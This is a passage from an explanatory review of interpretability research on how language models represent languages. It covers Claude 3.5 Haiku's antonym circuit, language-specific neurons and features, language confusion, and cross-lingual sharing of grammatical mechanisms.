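Neither number is a good estimate of how much the model shares overall. The researchers had picked out these 27 features because they were multilingual, which makes a high count more likely. But a transcoder can split one concept into several features that do the same job in the model, such as one for "small" in French and another for "small" in Chinese. The counts would then miss some of the sharing, which is why Lindsey and colleagues describe the generalisation they measure as a lower bound.

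### Three swaps

The researchers treat the prompt as an operation (find the antonym), an operand (small) and a language. If their description of the circuit is right, they should be able to change any one of these without changing the other two. They tested this in Claude itself by suppressing one group of features and activating another in its place.

| Part changed | Where the features are | Replacement | Answer |
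|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | middle layers, last token | synonym features | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | early layers, on the word for "small" | features for heat | an antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | first few layers, last token | features for another language | an antonym of "small" in the new language |

The synonym features came from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small", and the heat features came from the English question about the opposite of "hot". Both also worked on the French and Chinese prompts. If the model had a separate antonym circuit for each language, there would be no obvious reason for features taken from an English prompt to work in the other two.

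For the synonym swap, the researchers had to raise the synonym features to an unnaturally high level, six times their activity on the prompt they came from. The synonym overtook the antonym at about four times the original activity, and this crossover point was fairly similar in all three languages. If the English features had fitted the French and Chinese circuits badly, those languages should have needed a higher level than English.

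A factor of six still takes the model outside its normal range. In another experiment in the same study, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for other places. Features for places that were not US states had to be amplified more to change the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit the circuit less naturally. The same may be true of the synonym features. Or the transcoder may have captured only part of how the model represents the request for a synonym, and the extra strength makes up for the rest.

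During this swap, the features for "large" became less active, as the graph predicted. Features earlier in the circuit did not change, but this is weaker support for the graph because a change in the middle layers cannot affect earlier ones. The method also holds features before a chosen layer at fixed values, which guarantees some agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's answers.

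The operand swap changes the part of the meaning of "small" that matters for finding an antonym, and perhaps not everything the model represents about "small". Many features seem to respond simply to the words "small" and "hot", but the researchers chose the ones for size and heat because they had the most influence on the answer in the graphs.

Changing only the early language features changed the language of the answer, while the model still computed the opposite of "small". In small models trained on chosen mixtures of languages, Harrasse and colleagues changed the output language using a few features in the final layers. The two results are compatible because the early language features in Claude's circuit act through later features that promote words in a particular language.

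These swaps are evidence against separate machinery for each language, but they do not by themselves rule out an English pivot, because a model that worked in English internally would also work with an operation or operand taken from an English prompt. The features in the middle of the circuit are stronger evidence against a pivot, since they respond to texts in many languages. Inserting the operation from a Chinese prompt into an English one would be a stricter test.

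### The missing step in attention

The graphs don't show how the antonym features turn "small" into "large". These features mainly seem to change where attention heads attend, but the method treats attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their approach, and they drew the missing connection as a dotted line in their diagrams.

In the invented example above, the weight of 0.6 between "small" and "large" might come from a head that gives 60% of its attention to "petit". Without the antonym features, the head might give "petit" only 10% of its attention, and the edge would fall from 3 to 0.5. The antonym features would then account for most of the edge, but the graph would show no link from them to "large".

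Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap for the French prompt. An attention head compares a vector q from the position that receives information with a vector k from the position it might read:

score = qᵀ M k

The matrix M belongs to the head. If q and k are each a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. The largest terms show which pairs make the head attend from one position to the other. For this method, the team used sparse autoencoders instead of a cross-layer transcoder to break the residual stream into features.

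The researchers found that a limited set of attention heads connects "small" to "large". "Opposite" features at the receiving position help direct these heads. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model became much less likely to write "grand" and began to predict "petit" itself, or loose synonyms such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" features at the position the heads read from had a similar but smaller effect.

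This makes the synonym swap harder to interpret. If the model produces words like "petit" when it loses the antonym operation, some of the synonyms in the earlier experiment may have resulted from removing the antonym features rather than from adding the synonym features. The swap still shows that the antonym features are necessary for the usual answer.

The attention analysis also explains only why a head gives "petit" a high score. Heads divide their attention among all the positions, so the scores of the other words matter too. The result is for French, and whether the same heads perform this step in English and Chinese remains to be tested.

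### Why English is the default

The middle of the circuit uses features shared across many languages, but the ones that promote "large" often have stronger direct links to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on an extra step, in which features promote a particular word in a particular language.

English quotation marks also work differently from French ones. They have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that promote "large" in English, and instead suppress features that make the English word less likely. For example, one English quotation-mark feature has its strongest negative link to a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages, such as French, and makes them less likely in other languages, especially English. Suppressing that feature makes the English word more likely,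 an effect the researchers call double inhibition.

An example with invented numbers shows how this makes English the default. Suppose the shared "large" features add 2 to the score of "large" and 1 to the score of "grand". A Romance-language feature, when fully active, adds 2 to "grand" and subtracts 1 from "large". This feature is a quarter active when there is no clue about the language. A French quotation mark makes it fully active, and an English one switches it off.

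| Clue about the language | Score of "large" | Score of "grand" | Probability of "large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 1.5 | 56% |
| English quotation mark | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| French quotation mark | 1 | 3 | 12% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku favors English even when the prompt doesn't indicate which language to use. An English quotation mark strengthens this preference without promoting "large". The model answers in French only when something activates the feature that promotes French words.

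Stronger direct links to English could also explain much of what the logit lens shows in Llama-2, because the lens decodes the middle layers, before later, language-specific features have acted. This explanation is close to Wendler and colleagues' proposal of a concept space that leans towards English, though nobody has confirmed that Llama-2 and Claude have the same circuit.

Lindsey and colleagues take a similar position on whether models think in English. They conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses "genuinely multilingual features, especially in the middle layers", with English as the default output. In their view, the evidence for multilingual features is compatible with the finding by Schut and colleagues that models favour English representations, because the shared features are more strongly connected to English words.

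Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, goes further, saying that Claude sometimes thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages and that this suggests a kind of universal "language of thought". It also suggests that Claude could learn something in one language and use it in another. The antonym circuit makes this transfer plausible, but the three swaps don't test it because the model learned nothing from them.

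### How far three prompts can go

The swaps are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku does not use completely separate circuits for English, French and Chinese when it answers this question. One example can't show how often Claude uses shared circuits, however, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs and a biased sample. Their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If circuits with tidy, shared features are easier to interpret, the published examples will make the model look more uniform than it is.

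The researchers say that language-agnostic features were also central in the other examples they examined, including simple prompts whose translations shared no tokens. They also counted shared features across whole paragraphs, a broader measure than studying a few circuits. The short antonym prompts may understate the sharing, since Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the overlap between languages rises as a text gets longer.

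Like the word lists for Llama-2, the prompts use common words with close equivalents in the other languages. They also end with a quotation mark, which is a convenient position for the model to combine information about the language.

The error nodes could also contain small differences in meaning. Suppose that the model's state for "petit" contains a shared concept and a part specific to the French word, like the z_both discussed for activation patching. If the transcoder has a feature for the shared concept but not for the French part, the graph will show the shared feature and leave the rest as unexplained error. The circuit will then look more independent of language than the model is. The answer "grand" does not reveal the omission, because the shared part is enough to produce that answer.

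Dividing up the network in other ways can help show which results depend on the transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that feed-forward neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library that lets anyone draw attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, though not for Claude.

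A joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations includes a graph of the same French prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They say that work on small models has reproduced many of the original findings. They also warn that an attribution graph records one run, not a general algorithm, so a graph for "petit" can show how the model reached "grand" but not how it finds opposites in general.

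For that, researchers would have to compare graphs for many words and look for steps that recur. With addition, graphs of single sums show what look like entries from a lookup table, but a study of many sums together found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. The joint report suggests that transcoders can break up this kind of geometric structure, so separate antonym features might also be part of a larger pattern that can't be seen from any single prompt.

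## How does a model settle on the language of its answer?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of features detected the language of the prompt and activated others that made words in that language more likely. Researchers have looked for such language-specific parts in open-weight models, first among single neurons and then among sparse features.

### Neurons that respond to one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through Llama-2 and recorded how often each neuron in the feed-forward layers had a value above zero. They turned each neuron's frequencies into shares pₖ, one per language, that add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

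LAPE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. A neuron might be active on 60% of Chinese tokens but only 3% of French and 3% of Spanish ones. Dividing each rate by the sum of all three gives shares of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, which have an entropy of 0.53 bits. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has an entropy of 1.58 bits, so low values indicate language-specific neurons.

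Selecting by entropy alone would also pick out a neuron that is active on one Chinese token in a million and on no other tokens. The team therefore kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and required each to be active on a large share of tokens in at least one language (51.5% in the 70B model). This left about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons. Each language had between 5,000 and 6,200 of them, except English, which had only 836. If the shared parts of Llama-2 lean towards English, many neurons used for English are active in every language, and this method would miss them.

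The team then set these neurons to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Without the Chinese neurons, the average grade for Chinese fell from 4.30 to 2.46, whereas switching off random neurons left it at 4.18. Switching off one language's neurons also lowered the grades for related languages. Without the French neurons, the average for Spanish fell from 3.51 to 2.29, almost as far as it fell without the Spanish neurons. In one example, the model had to describe the view from Mount Everest in simplified Chinese. With the neurons off, it still wrote about the climb, but in traditional characters mixed with English phrases.

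Raising the neurons' activations to their usual level for a language had the opposite effect. Before the edit, Llama-2 answered only 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian; afterward, it answered 99% in Indonesian. The grade for content rose only from 4.16 to 4.28, so the neurons seem to affect the choice of language more than the quality of the answer.

Most of the language-specific neurons are near the two ends of the network. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues think the early neurons bring different languages into a shared space and the late ones turn the result into words of one language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) did not find the early group in Llama-3.1, where language-specific neurons are mostly in layers 17 to 28 of 32. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) suggests why an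 early group could be hard to find. Most of the neurons that move hidden states into the shared space serve several languages, while most of those that move them out are language-specific.

These neurons may respond partly to script. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in Llama-2 are the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same entropy measure, argues that script matters more than the structure of the language.

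### Sparse features for single languages

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to sparse features because single neurons are hard to interpret. They applied the adapted method, SAE-LAPE, to Llama 3.2 1B, using 15 languages and about two million features across 16 layers. They kept features that, in at least one language, were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts. They counted a feature as language-specific if its frequency in one language was more than twice its frequency in any other.

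Of the features that passed the 10% filter, 540 are language-specific and 503 are shared by several languages. These counts don't measure how much of the model is shared, because the filter excludes rare features, such as one for flowers. Language-specific features and those shared by two to eight languages are mostly in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more are mostly in the early and middle layers.

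The features also suggest how the model recognises the language of its input. On an English sentence, features in the first three layers respond to words such as "the", "has" and "of". Features in later layers respond to phrases, and some in the last layer are active across almost the whole sentence. Counting active features identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard language classifier. But the features' language labels can be misleading. For example, one "Japanese" feature is strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words.

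Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language but had relatively little effect on the others. The effects of suppressing neurons were less confined to one language. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features common to all 15 languages, prediction got worse in every language. Strengthening one language's features could switch the output to that language, and in programs the model changed the language of the comments while leaving the code in English. Strengthening the features further often produced incoherent text.

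Sparse features are not the best tool for this kind of control, however. *CLaS-Bench* steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 32 languages and scored each method from 0 to 100 on whether the answer was in the right language and still relevant:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Vector from the difference between two languages' average hidden states | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 67.7 |
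| Sparse features | 42.3 |

Some failures don't show in the averages. For Maltese, the difference vector scored 15.6, while a plain instruction scored 68.7. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also warns against blaming the sparse features themselves for the low score, because dictionaries existed for only five layers and the two vector methods acted at different depths.

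### English first, then content, then the target language

These edits don't show at which layer the language becomes fixed. Qian and Scherrer measured this in *Language Defaults Before Content*, using sentences that a model translates well between one pair of languages and badly between another. For example, Gemma-3-4B might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the good run's prompt into the bad run, one layer at a time. They did this only for the first step of the translation, so any effect on the rest of it comes from a single changed vector.

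A copied state could supply the content of the sentence, the output language or both. To separate these effects, the researchers also tried three alternatives that don't contain that sentence's content: a state from a different sentence, the average state over all the good runs, and a steering vector made from the average difference between good and bad runs.

In six pairs of directions, the good run translated into English. Copying before layer 15 of Gemma's 34 layers had almost no effect. Copying at layer 16 raised the output's match with the English reference translation by 28.5 points on chrF++, a 100-point measure of overlap in characters and words. A state from the wrong sentence raised it by the same amount, and the average state and steering vector raised it slightly more. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair. The copy therefore supplied the output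 language, and the content of the copied state made no measurable contribution.

In the seven pairs that control for content, both runs have the same target language, such as Kashmiri into English and Hindi into English. The language can't change in these pairs, so only better content can raise the score. At layer 16, a state from the right sentence was only 0.43 points better than one from the wrong sentence. At layer 17, the gap was 4.43 points. A state from the right sentence raised the score by 1.79, and one from the wrong sentence lowered it by 2.35.

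A reading test pointed to the same layer. It used four-option questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Copying the state from the successful run into the failed run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying a state from another question left accuracy near chance. The copied state may have carried little more than the letter of the right option, so the translation controls are better evidence about content.

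Qian and Scherrer also removed from the copied states the sparse features specific to individual sentences. This improved the match with the English reference by 4.6 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.6 at layer 17 and by 18.5 at layer 28. Removing random features gave a worse match at every layer they report.

Target languages other than English mostly took effect later, at layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. Copying changed Khmer output to Chinese in at most 44% of cases, Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in 12% and Ukrainian to Russian in 8%. Because copying rarely changed the output between closely related languages, the evidence for this stage depends more on the logit lens. When Gemma translates English into Russian, the lens gives Cyrillic tokens at most 10% up to layer 23, 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33.

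The lens is also the main reason to call English a default, since the patching showed only that a state from a run heading towards an English answer can make another run answer in English. When Gemma translates into Nynorsk, the probability of English grammatical words rises from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then falls to 3%. Schut and colleagues rarely saw such words before non-English text, but they examined every word of longer passages, while the Nynorsk percentages cover only the first word of a translation.

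The order was the same in all three models:

| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first two stages are less distinct in Llama. English takes over gradually between layers 10 and 13, and the right sentence already has a small advantage at layer 13. In Gemma, the early stage covers English and other widely used languages in Latin script, including Italian. Dumas and colleagues' finding that Llama-2 settles on Italian before the concept may therefore not conflict with the target language being chosen late.

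Qian and Scherrer could not reproduce the switch to English by editing a small set of sparse features in Gemma. They edited three to seven hand-checked features per layer, and at most 5% of outputs were in English, no more than without the edit. Copying states or using the steering vector produced English in 76% to 97% of outputs. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) reports more success in Llama-3 8B, where steering a sparse set of features made Hindi or Spanish the default language. The number of tokens and layers edited may matter. Andrylie and colleagues changed the output language by adding features at every token and in many layers, whereas the failed edits in Gemma affected one token at one layer.

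### Answers in the wrong language

Models sometimes answer in a language the user didn't ask for, or slip foreign words into an answer. Researchers call this language confusion. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, using four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On average, 96.7% of responses had no words from a wrong language when English was allowed, compared with only 63.3% when all English counted as an error. The gap shows that most of the stray words were English, though the stricter figure exaggerates the problem because abbreviations and technical terms often stay in English.

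Language confusion can be much worse in a model without multilingual tuning. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, found that Llama3-8B wrote every line in the right language in 99.5% of its responses to English prompts, but in only 19% of its responses to German prompts and 8% to Hindi prompts. The average over 15 languages was 36.5%. When they replaced only the first wrong-language token in each confused response with the token a multilingually tuned version would have chosen, the average rose to 68.9%.

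A failure to switch from English to the target language in the late layers would explain these errors. Using the tuned lens, Nie and colleagues saw English tokens in the middle layers for both correct and confused responses, but the target language overtook English in the last few layers only for correct ones. The persistence of English in confused responses is weak evidence, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, which is usually English in those responses.

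Their editing experiment is more convincing. They looked for neurons that pushed the model towards the wrong token and that mattered much less after multilingual tuning. Most of the influential neurons were in the final layers. Setting 100 of the selected neurons to zero raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%, while accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test fell only from 46.4% to 44.9%. Zeroing the neurons that were most often influential, chosen without comparing the model before and after tuning, had no effect.

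An English default can't explain every case. For example, Llama-3.1-8B once put Ukrainian words into a Korean answer. When *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added an irrelevant foreign sentence to English questions, the same model sometimes switched to Hindi. In those cases, it seems to have taken the output language from the wrong part of the prompt. A scorer that looks for the exact English answer would count a correct Hindi answer as a hallucination.

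Random sampling also contributes to switches into the wrong language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where Qwen3-8B might switch language and found that the wrong-language token was the most probable one only 56.7% of the time. A token in the right language was among the top three in 99.3% of cases.

Choo and colleagues trained on this kind of point, lowering the probability of wrong-language tokens where an error began. The share of clean responses rose from 96.7% to 99.2%, with English still allowed, and average accuracy on other tasks hardly changed. Wrong-language tokens that received no training signal also became less likely. The researchers suspect that these tokens depend on the same language-specific parts of the network as the tokens that were trained against.

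### Does editing language neurons improve a model's abilities?

A neuron that is active mainly on Hindi need not contain anything that would make the model better at tasks in Hindi. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it in other languages. Setting the target language's neurons to their average activity changed accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu, and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. Training the neurons instead brought no improvement, and randomly chosen neurons did about as well. Mondal and colleagues think the neurons also help with the task itself, so overwriting them removes information the model needs.

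Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, chose neurons the same way and had more success. They trained only the weights of those neurons, 0.2% to 1% of the model, on up to 100 million tokens of text in each of 12 less-resourced languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. On average, this improved performance in those languages more than training the whole model or an equal number of random neurons did. Llama-3.1-8B's score on general tests barely changed, from 63.1 to 63.0.

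Gurgurov and colleagues point out that the earlier study used better-resourced languages and trained small add-on matrices instead of the neurons' own weights. Mondal's team tested whether a skill learned in English would carry over to a target language without task examples in that language, whereas Gurgurov's team taught the model the language from new text. The positive result shows that these neurons are a good place to add knowledge of a language, but it doesn't overturn the negative result on transfer from English.

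## Is grammar shared across languages as well as meaning?

The experiments so far mostly used content words such as "flower", "lemon" and "small", which have close equivalents in many languages. Grammar is a harder test because languages differ in which distinctions they mark. The Spanish verb "hablar" (to speak) has six present-tense forms, one for each combination of person and number. English has only "speak" and "speaks", Swedish uses "talar" for every subject, and Chinese verbs don't change for person, number or tense. Languages also differ in how they divide categories such as number and gender. Arabic has a dual form for exactly two things, and the word for "table" is feminine in French but masculine in German.

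A model could share the concept of plurality across languages without sharing the rule that a verb must agree with its subject. Grammar also makes it easier to test whether a model uses English as a pivot. If a model translated Spanish into English and applied English grammar, English verb endings would not help it choose between "hablo" (I speak) and "hablas" (you speak).

### Features for number, gender and tense

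Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical concepts in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and the more multilingual Aya-23-8B. They used sentences in 23 languages from a collection that labels the grammar of every word. They trained a simple classifier to detect each concept in each language, such as past tense in Turkish, from the hidden states. They then estimated how strongly each feature from a sparse autoencoder influenced each classifier.

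For every concept, they compared the 32 most influential features in each language. Up to half were the same across languages, and the overlap was larger for concepts that many languages mark, such as number. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap was about the same in both models, even though the models were trained on different text.

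The researchers then removed the features that were influential in at least two languages, and the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama-3 fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small group of features accounted for most of the drop.

These tests show what the classifiers rely on, which may not be what the model relies on. The researchers also set single features to extreme values while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, and rarely affected the other two properties. But some concepts needed more than one feature, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language. The gender examples depended on pronouns such as "he" and "she", so they don't test the grammatical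 gender of nouns, which English lacks.

The features may also make the model look more uniform across languages than it is. The researchers trained the autoencoder mainly on English text, so it may have few features for grammar that English doesn't use. When they replaced Llama's hidden states with the autoencoder's approximations, the model kept 93% of its predictive ability on English text but only 81% on Chinese.

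### The same attention heads for verb endings

Even if languages share a feature for "plural", a model might apply it through different circuits in each language. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, found both shared and language-specific components in small models. In one task, BLOOM-560M had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives a drink, which takes the same steps in English and Chinese. The attention heads' activation frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated English task. In a second task, Qwen2-0.5B had to repeat a verb in the past tense. A head that copies the verb was active in both languages, but a head that promotes past-tense forms was frequently active only in English.

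*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 languages in six models from five families. The verb changes with its subject in 24 of the languages and partly in English, but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish.

Each prompt named a verb and a subject and asked for the present-tense form, in the language being tested. The researchers ran each prompt with two subjects and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the first run into the second. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly and verbs whose two forms differ in the last token, such as Spanish "met-o" (I put) and "met-es" (you put).

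To measure a head's importance, let Δ be the score of the first run's ending minus the score of the second run's ending:

recovery = (Δ after copying − Δ in second run) / (Δ in first run − Δ in second run)

If Δ is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second, and copying a head raises Δ to −2, that head recovers 2/8, or 25%, of the difference. Repeating this for every head gives a map of the heads that matter in a language. Gidi and colleagues then correlated the maps of different languages within the same model, ignoring whether a head helped or hindered the right ending.

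The average correlation among languages with verb endings was 0.59. The table gives the averages for the four contrasts they tested, with Spanish and English forms as examples:

| Subjects | Spanish | English | Correlation between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| I / you | hablo / hablas | speak / speak | 0.66 |
| I / he | hablo / habla | speak / speaks | 0.62 |
| he / they | habla / hablan | speaks / speak | 0.55 |
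| we / they | hablamos / hablan | speak / speak | 0.51 |

English verbs mark only the second and third contrasts, but the sharing is just as strong for the other two, with both pairs averaging 0.59. The shared heads therefore can't simply be applying the English rule for adding "-s", although they might still use an English-like representation of the pronoun.

Languages without verb endings have no competing form, so for these comparisons the researchers instead recorded how much each head raised the score of the correct form. The maps were much more similar between two languages with endings than between one with endings and one without. In all six models, English's map also became more similar to those of the languages with endings when the contrast involved "speaks".

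The lower similarity could partly be noise. If the answer is "speak" for both subjects, changing the subject may barely change its score, leaving little for any head to restore. Noisy maps would correlate poorly with any other map, and the maps of languages without endings were indeed not very similar to one another. The correlations among languages with endings are better evidence of sharing.

Larger models didn't consistently share more. Similarity rose with size in some model families but levelled off or changed little in others. It also tended to rise during the pretraining of one BLOOM model.

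### Moving grammar from one language to another

A model might use the same attention heads for two languages even if the signals they carry for one language don't work in the other. A stricter test of shared grammar is to take a grammatical signal from one language and use it in another. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that Gemma 2B has a direction representing the subject's number, which could switch the verb between singular and plural across English and Spanish. The researchers warned that this might not hold for more distant languages.

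Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, extended the test to 15 languages, including Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They studied three constructions:

- agreement in number, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are"
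- the gender of a pronoun, as in "Mary lied because she"
- clauses with a missing object, as in "I know what she saw", compared with "I know that she saw the"

Not every language has all three, and only seven languages were available for the last one.

For each language and construction, they trained a direction a, a vector of length 1. If b is the hidden state for "The man" and s is the state for "The men", the intervention changes b to:

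b + (s·a − b·a)a

Suppose "The man" has a value of −2 along this direction and "The men" has a value of 3. The intervention replaces −2 with 3 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Training adjusts the direction until this replacement makes the model predict "are" instead of "is". The researchers then applied the English direction to Italian sentences, without further training, to see whether the model's prediction changed from "è" (is) to "sono" (are).

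Directions transferred between languages for all three constructions in all four models. They had significantly less effect on the other constructions, or when the two possible answers were unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". The directions for grammatical number also worked when the choice was between "has" and "have", so they don't just contain translations of "is" and "are". The evidence from new words was weaker for missing objects.

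Directions transferred better between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues measured typological distance, the grammatical difference between two languages, using a database of syntactic features such as word order. At all nine sentence positions they tested, greater distance went with less transfer, and the transfer score fell by between 0.32 and 1.04 for each standard deviation increase in distance. Language family was a less reliable guide, since transfer within a family was not consistently better than transfer overall. Model size had no significant effect on its own, but distance mattered slightly more in larger models at some positions.

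Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found a similar gradient in Gemma-3-4B with a different method. In each language, they selected the 1% of units that responded most differently to correct and incorrect verb agreement. Among 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more of these units. Among 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton.

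For agreement in general, English shared 10% of its units with Russian but only 2.2% with Chinese, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Agreement in Chinese includes matching a noun with its classifier, a kind of counting word that has no close equivalent in English. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether units found in one language control agreement in another, so their cross-language result is only a correlation.

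### Why a gradient counts against an English pivot

The finding that transfer is stronger between more similar languages doesn't fit the idea that a model translates everything into English and applies English grammar. If a model worked this way, a signal for grammatical number would pass from Spanish to English and then from English to Bulgarian. Its success would depend on how well each language connects to English, not on how similar Spanish and Bulgarian are. For example, if each step preserved 80% of the effect for Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian alike, transfer from Spanish would be 64% to both Italian and Bulgarian, even though Italian is more similar to Spanish.

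Distance between two languages still predicted transfer after Boguraev and colleagues used a statistical model that gave every language its own baseline, both as a source and as a target. This adjustment partly addresses the objection that languages such as French, German and Dutch, which are similar to English as well as to one another, might transfer well because they all connect well to English. The baseline for French can account for a good connection to English, but not for extra transfer between French and Italian in particular.

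A pivot might also favour the languages with the most training text. In mGPT, the one model with open training data, the languages that transferred well to others also tended to receive transfer well, and they were most similar to the rest of the sample. Transfer correlated weakly with the amount of training text for number and missing objects (0.23 and 0.20) but strongly for pronoun gender (0.72). Each correlation covers only 7 to 13 languages, so this is weak evidence at best.

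The gradient is also evidence against a fully language-neutral grammar, which would work equally well in Italian and Bulgarian. Models instead seem to reuse parts of their grammar where languages have similar structures. Those parts may still lean towards English, as Brinkmann and colleagues expect in models trained mostly on English.

### Could shared tokens or script explain the gradient?

Languages with similar grammar often have similar words. Boguraev and colleagues found that typological distance was closely correlated with the number of tokens and related words two languages share, and they had too few languages to separate the effects. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) cites several studies in which performance across languages followed script more closely than linguistic similarity. Indonesian, for example, uses the Latin alphabet and transfers better with English than other Asian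 languages do.

Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because Boguraev and colleagues also found transfer above the control level between languages with no script in common. The verb-ending results suggest the same. Languages with endings had similar maps even though they included Hindi, Greek and Russian, which use different scripts, while the group without endings included Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which share an alphabet and many words with German. However, noise in the maps could explain part of that contrast.

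*Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) compared ways to predict how well performance transfers between languages. Token overlap correlated with transfer at 0.22, and a simple typological distance at 0.15. But a model that used the full set of typological features explained 49% of the variation in transfer for languages it had not seen, eleven times as much as the best single measure. The comparison is uneven because this model could combine many features, while token overlap is one number. Even so, a single distance score probably understates how much grammar matters.

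*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* provides the strongest evidence that script matters. When the researchers rewrote Hindi in Latin letters, Llama-3.2-1B used a largely different set of language-specific neurons and features. Across the non-Latin-script languages they tested, the overlap between the sets for the original and rewritten text was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between the rewritten text and English was close to zero. Shuffling the words, which disrupts the grammar but keeps the tokens, changed the set much less. For Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap between the original and shuffled text often stayed above 0.7.

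But the study selected neurons and features that were active mainly in one language, which excludes most of the shared grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found. Script may therefore determine much of how a model recognises a language without determining which grammar it shares across languages. Researchers could test this by training a direction for grammatical number on Hindi in its usual script and applying it to the same sentences in Latin letters. The words and grammar would be identical, so any loss of transfer would come from the script or the tokens.

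## Does the shared fraction grow with model size and training?

The experiments on antonyms and verb agreement each examined a single task. They show that languages share some features and attention heads, but not how much languages share on ordinary text or whether they share more in larger models. In the best-known comparison, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

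### Counting features on a paragraph and its translation

The researchers took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They ran every version through the model and listed the features that activated anywhere in the text. For each pair of languages and each layer, they computed the intersection over union of the two sets of features.

Suppose that in one layer, 400 features are active on an English paragraph, 350 are active on its French translation, and 150 are active on both. Then 400 + 350 − 150 = 600 different features are active on at least one of the two texts, so the score is 150/600 = 0.25.

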